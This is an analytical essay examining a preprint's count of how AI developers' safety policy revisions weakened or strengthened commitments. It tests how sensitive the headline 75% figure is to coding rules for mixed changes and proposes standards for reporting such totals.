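Zhu reports in a preprint, as the headline figure, that 230 of 306 traced material changes (75%) weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. A traced change affects a commitment that was already in the older version, so the 306 exclude new commitments. The 95% confidence interval of 70% to 80% accounts for chance in what developers happened to revise, but not for the possibility that another coder would label the same rows differently. Coders are most likely to disagree about the 54 changes flagged as mixed.

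### What the mixed changes do to the 75%

The codebook counts every mixed change as weakened, but Zhu also reports the weakened share with mixed changes excluded, which is 177 of 252, or 70%. Excluding them is a mild alternative because it assumes nothing about their direction. The table adds harsher alternatives. Its third and fourth rows are Zhu's figures, and the others are calculated from the same counts.

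| Treatment of the 54 mixed changes | Changes in the weaker direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All count as tightened | 177 of 306 | 58% |
| Each counts as half loosened, half tightened | 204 of 306 | 67% |
| Left out | 177 of 252 | 70% |
| As published | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| All count as loosened | 231 of 306 | 75% |

The last two rows differ by one because one mixed change seems to have the outcome "strengthened", contrary to the rule.

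The choice of rule therefore changes the result by about 17 points, enough to put it well outside the published confidence interval. Most traced changes still go in the weaker direction under every rule in the table. The same kind of interval around the lowest figure is about 52% to 63%, which is entirely above half.

The 58% is a limit, not an estimate. To get it, a coder would have to treat every mixed change as a tightening, even one in which a developer replaced a firm duty with a promise of a short summary.

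### How many labels would have to be wrong

The 306 changes consist of 177 weakenings without a flag, 75 strengthenings without a flag and 54 mixed changes. The share of weakenings is lowest when all the mixed changes are counted as strengthenings, which gives 177 weakenings and 129 strengthenings. In that case, 24 of the 177 weakenings (14%) would have to be recoded as strengthenings to bring the share down to 50%.

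The lowest break-even comes from counting every two-way change as tightened, so a row can switch without being a plain tightening. A coder only has to find a stricter part that the first coder missed. Leaving out two-way changes or counting them as half gives a much higher break-even. Clear weakenings outnumber clear strengthenings by 102, so 102 of the 177 clear weakenings would have to turn out to be two-way.

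Finding 24 is plausible. The codebook labels the removal of a number as a weakening without a flag, and four such changes discussed earlier can be read as two-way: Anthropic's compute trigger, xAI's dishonesty rate, Naver's sixfold increase and DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research. Moving these four alone would lower the 58% to between 56% and 57%. They were chosen because they looked ambiguous, so the proportion of two-way changes among them can't be used to estimate the proportion in the other rows.

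Relocated commitments also add to the count. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to set up ways for staff to raise issues about the policy. This promise now appears in a separate policy on noncompliance, and Zhu coded it as relocated, which puts it among the 230. If the separate policy is equally binding, the only change is that Anthropic can now drop the promise without revising its main policy. But the pairs with a revision account contain only eight relocations, and the overall share without relocations is still 75%.

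An earlier version of the preprint gives some idea of how much re-examining rows can change the count. Before Zhu re-examined the rows on which the re-runs disagreed with the existing codes, there were 299 traced changes, 229 of them in the weaker direction and 44 with the flag. About 37 of the 186 clear weakenings would have had to switch to reach the break-even. Re-examining 249 rows added ten flags and cut the break-even to 24. Another round would probably find less, since the first covered the most disputed rows. But every run followed the codebook to the same answer on the remaining rows, so the checks can't reveal problems in the codebook itself, such as how it treats lost numbers.

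On the fifty-row sample, the share of changes that the two other Claude models coded as weaker was seven or eight points below Zhu's. The same gap across all 306 changes would be 21 to 24 changes, which is close to the break-even. The comparison is rough because the gap is at most four of the fifty rows, and some of those may be mixed changes, which the lowest case has already moved.

A strict coder might well find 24 more two-way changes, but would have to count all 78 two-way changes as tightenings to bring the share of loosenings down to half. It is hard to think of a good reason to do that. The claim that most traced changes loosened a commitment is therefore fairly secure, but the "three quarters" figure depends on the codebook's rule.

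The lead of weakenings over tightenings is smaller when Anthropic is excluded and mixed changes are counted as tightened. Zhu recalculated the share of weakenings without each developer in turn, and it was lowest, at 67%, without Anthropic. If the mixed changes are spread across developers in proportion to their weakenings, about 29 of them belong to the other developers. Counting those as tightened lowers the share to about 98 of 189, or 52%. The proportional split is an assumption, but the calculation shows that Anthropic's two large revisions account for much of the lead.

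### New commitments are outside the total

The newer versions contain 173 commitments that have no counterpart in the older ones. If all of them counted as tightenings, 230 of 479 changes, or 48%, would be weakenings. Counting them this way changes that share by 27 points, more than any treatment of the mixed changes does.

Zhu had good reason to keep additions separate, because a new promise on another subject doesn't show whether a developer keeps its old ones. Many additions may also bind the developer very little, because the codebook counts statements with words as weak as "may" and "could". Meta's revision has 57 additions, and some of its new text, such as the passages on physical autonomy, restricts nothing. Naver's count is too high because its 2024 framework is public only as a summary, so commitments that were in the full text may look new.

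The additions still matter when describing a revision as a whole. "75% of changes weakened a commitment" is wrong without the word "traced" before "changes", and a reader who doesn't know what "traced" means will probably think the figure covers every change the developers made.

### Single revisions

The pooled majority is based on 306 changes, but most single revisions have far fewer. The last column of this table shows how many labels in each pair would have to switch sides to tie or reverse the majority.

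| Pair | Weaker | Stronger | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 19 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 edition | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI, February 10 to 20, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
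| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 7 |

Zhu reports that nine of the twelve pairs have a weakening majority. If the 53 mixed changes on the weaker side had been distributed across the pairs in the most damaging way, and all of them counted as tightened, as many as seven of the nine majorities would disappear at once. Anthropic's two would be the hardest to overturn, requiring 19 such changes in one revision and 26 in the other. The preprint charts the mixed changes for each pair, and the released coding sheet marks them row by row, so a reader can compare the number in any revision with the last column.

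The default already counts any mixed changes as weakenings, so they are included in the 11 for Meta's revision and the 6 for DeepMind's latest one. It therefore can't move either revision any closer to a weakening majority. Meta's rule for High models is one of these mixed changes, and if it counted as tightened, Meta would have 10 weakenings and 14 strengthenings.

A stricter search for loosenings would shift the count the other way. If a coder found one small concession among Meta's 13 strengthenings, the pair would be tied, and two would give it a weakening majority. DeepMind's pair would be tied after two and reversed after three. One commitment can easily contain both a strengthening and a loosening, as Meta's new cyber scenario does by lowering the bar for the target's defences and raising it for the harm done. A headline claim that Meta or DeepMind strengthened more than it weakened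 would therefore depend on a few labels.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of AI companies, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. This judgment covers only pledges to pause, so it can be correct even for a company that strengthened most of its other commitments. It is doubtful for Meta, because Meta's rule for High models loosened on only one reading, and its new rule for Critical models has a softer name but a firmer condition.

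The totals in Zhu's tables also differ by one change. For DeepMind's revision from 2.0 to 3.0, one table lists 17 changes in the weaker direction and 7 strengthenings, or 24 in all, while another lists 23 traced changes. The strengthenings for all pairs add up to 77, one more than the overall total of 306 allows. The weakening share for the DeepMind pair is 71% or 74% depending on the table, and the overall share changes by less than half a point.

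### Which changes go unannounced

Zhu also found that readers could identify a smaller share of weakenings than of strengthenings from the developers' own accounts. In the eight pairs with an account, readers could not identify 130 of 187 weakenings (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Zhu suggests that organisations describe what they add and say less about what they loosen, but does not infer that anyone intended this.

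The default label may produce part of this gap. Suppose a developer extends its tests to cyber risks and, in the same commitment, changes "will delay release" to "may delay release", but announces only the cyber tests. The codebook labels the commitment weakened. A reader of the announcement would not learn that it had weakened, so the change counts as only partially announced, and Zhu's strict measure treats partial announcements as unidentified. If the developer had left the release rule alone, the same announcement would have counted as complete.

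The strict measure correctly records that this reader missed a loosening, but it skews the comparison between mixed commitments and those that only tighten. Either kind can go unidentified because the developer didn't mention the change, but a mixed commitment can also go unidentified because the developer mentioned only the tightening.

The default can also move an unannounced change from one side of the comparison to the other. DeepMind used to require an adequate safety case before making a model generally available, and Version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment. The first pass coded this as a strengthening. But the "appropriate corporate governance body" that judged the safety case also became an "appropriate governance function", so Zhu changed the code to weakened. DeepMind's announcement mentioned neither edit. A rather small loosening therefore turned an unannounced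 strengthening into an unannounced weakening, which widens the gap by lowering one count and raising the other.

The published figures allow a partial test. Removing a commitment outright has a clear direction, so the default doesn't affect how it is labeled. Readers could not identify 23 of 31 removals (74%), still well above the 52% for strengthenings. This suggests that the gap is partly real, though 31 is a small number and developers may leave removals unlisted for reasons unrelated to appearances.

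However, Zhu finds no significant difference between weakenings and strengthenings on a lenient measure, which counts a change as unidentified only if the account does not mention even its general subject. An account that mentions the tightening half of a mixed change passes, so this measure avoids the problem. The default label could explain the result, but so could developers announcing new duties precisely and loosened ones by topic.

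The size of the effect depends on how many mixed changes went unidentified, which the preprint's tables do not show. The next table counts 43 of the 53 mixed changes on the weaker side as strengthenings. That is the number that would be in pairs with an account if these mixed changes were distributed in the same proportion as the weakenings.

| Assumption | Unidentified weakenings | Unidentified strengthenings |
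|---|---|---|
| As published | 130 of 187 (70%) | 28 of 54 (52%) |
| Mixed changes go unidentified as often as other weakenings | 100 of 144 (69%) | 58 of 97 (60%) |
| All mixed changes go unidentified except Meta's High rule, which Meta announced | 88 of 144 (61%) | 70 of 97 (72%) |

The gap shrinks from 18 points to 10 under the middle assumption and reverses under the last. The last assumption is extreme, but the published totals don't rule it out.

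Zhu finds the same pattern in seven of the eight pairs, by margins of 2 to 80 points, but comparing pairs one at a time does not help much because no pair has more than 13 strengthenings. OpenAI's pair has two, so one label can move its rate by 50 points.

The coding sheet can be used to settle this, because each row has the outcome, the flags, the announcement code and the words Zhu quoted from the developer's account. A coder could take the mixed changes that were partially announced and count the accounts that mention only the tightening half. It would be better to code the two halves separately and record whether the account identifies each one. Until someone does this, the safest statement is that loosenings seem to go unannounced more often than tightenings, by an uncertain margin.

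### What to report with a total

Anyone who publishes a total for the direction of changes should print four things beside it:

1. The number of ambiguous changes, by kind if the coders agreed well enough on the kinds.
2. The rule that gave them a direction, and whether the team adopted it before or after seeing the first codes.
3. The range, meaning the share if all of them loosened and the share if all of them tightened.
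4. The result under at least one other rule that somebody might actually use, such as leaving them out.

The range shows whether any choice could overturn the result, while the other rule shows what a reasonable colleague would probably have found.

For Zhu's data, a statement that lets readers apply their own rule could read: "Of 306 traced changes, 177 loosened a commitment, 75 tightened one and 54 did both. Under a rule adopted after the first pass, the 54 count as loosened, which makes the loosened share 75%. The share is 70% if they are left out and 58% if they all count as tightened. A further 173 commitments were new."

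A majority holds however the ambiguous changes are coded if its lead among the clear changes is larger than the number of ambiguous ones. In the pooled data the lead is 102 and there are 54 ambiguous changes, so the majority holds. If an individual revision fails this check, a team should report the three counts without saying which direction has the majority.

The label also affects comparisons over time. The weakening share was 78% for the six revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72% for the six that followed, and relabeling ten changes in the later group would close that gap. The coder should report the number of mixed changes in each period, because if they all count as weakened, the share will fall when developers merely start putting loosenings and tightenings in separate clauses.
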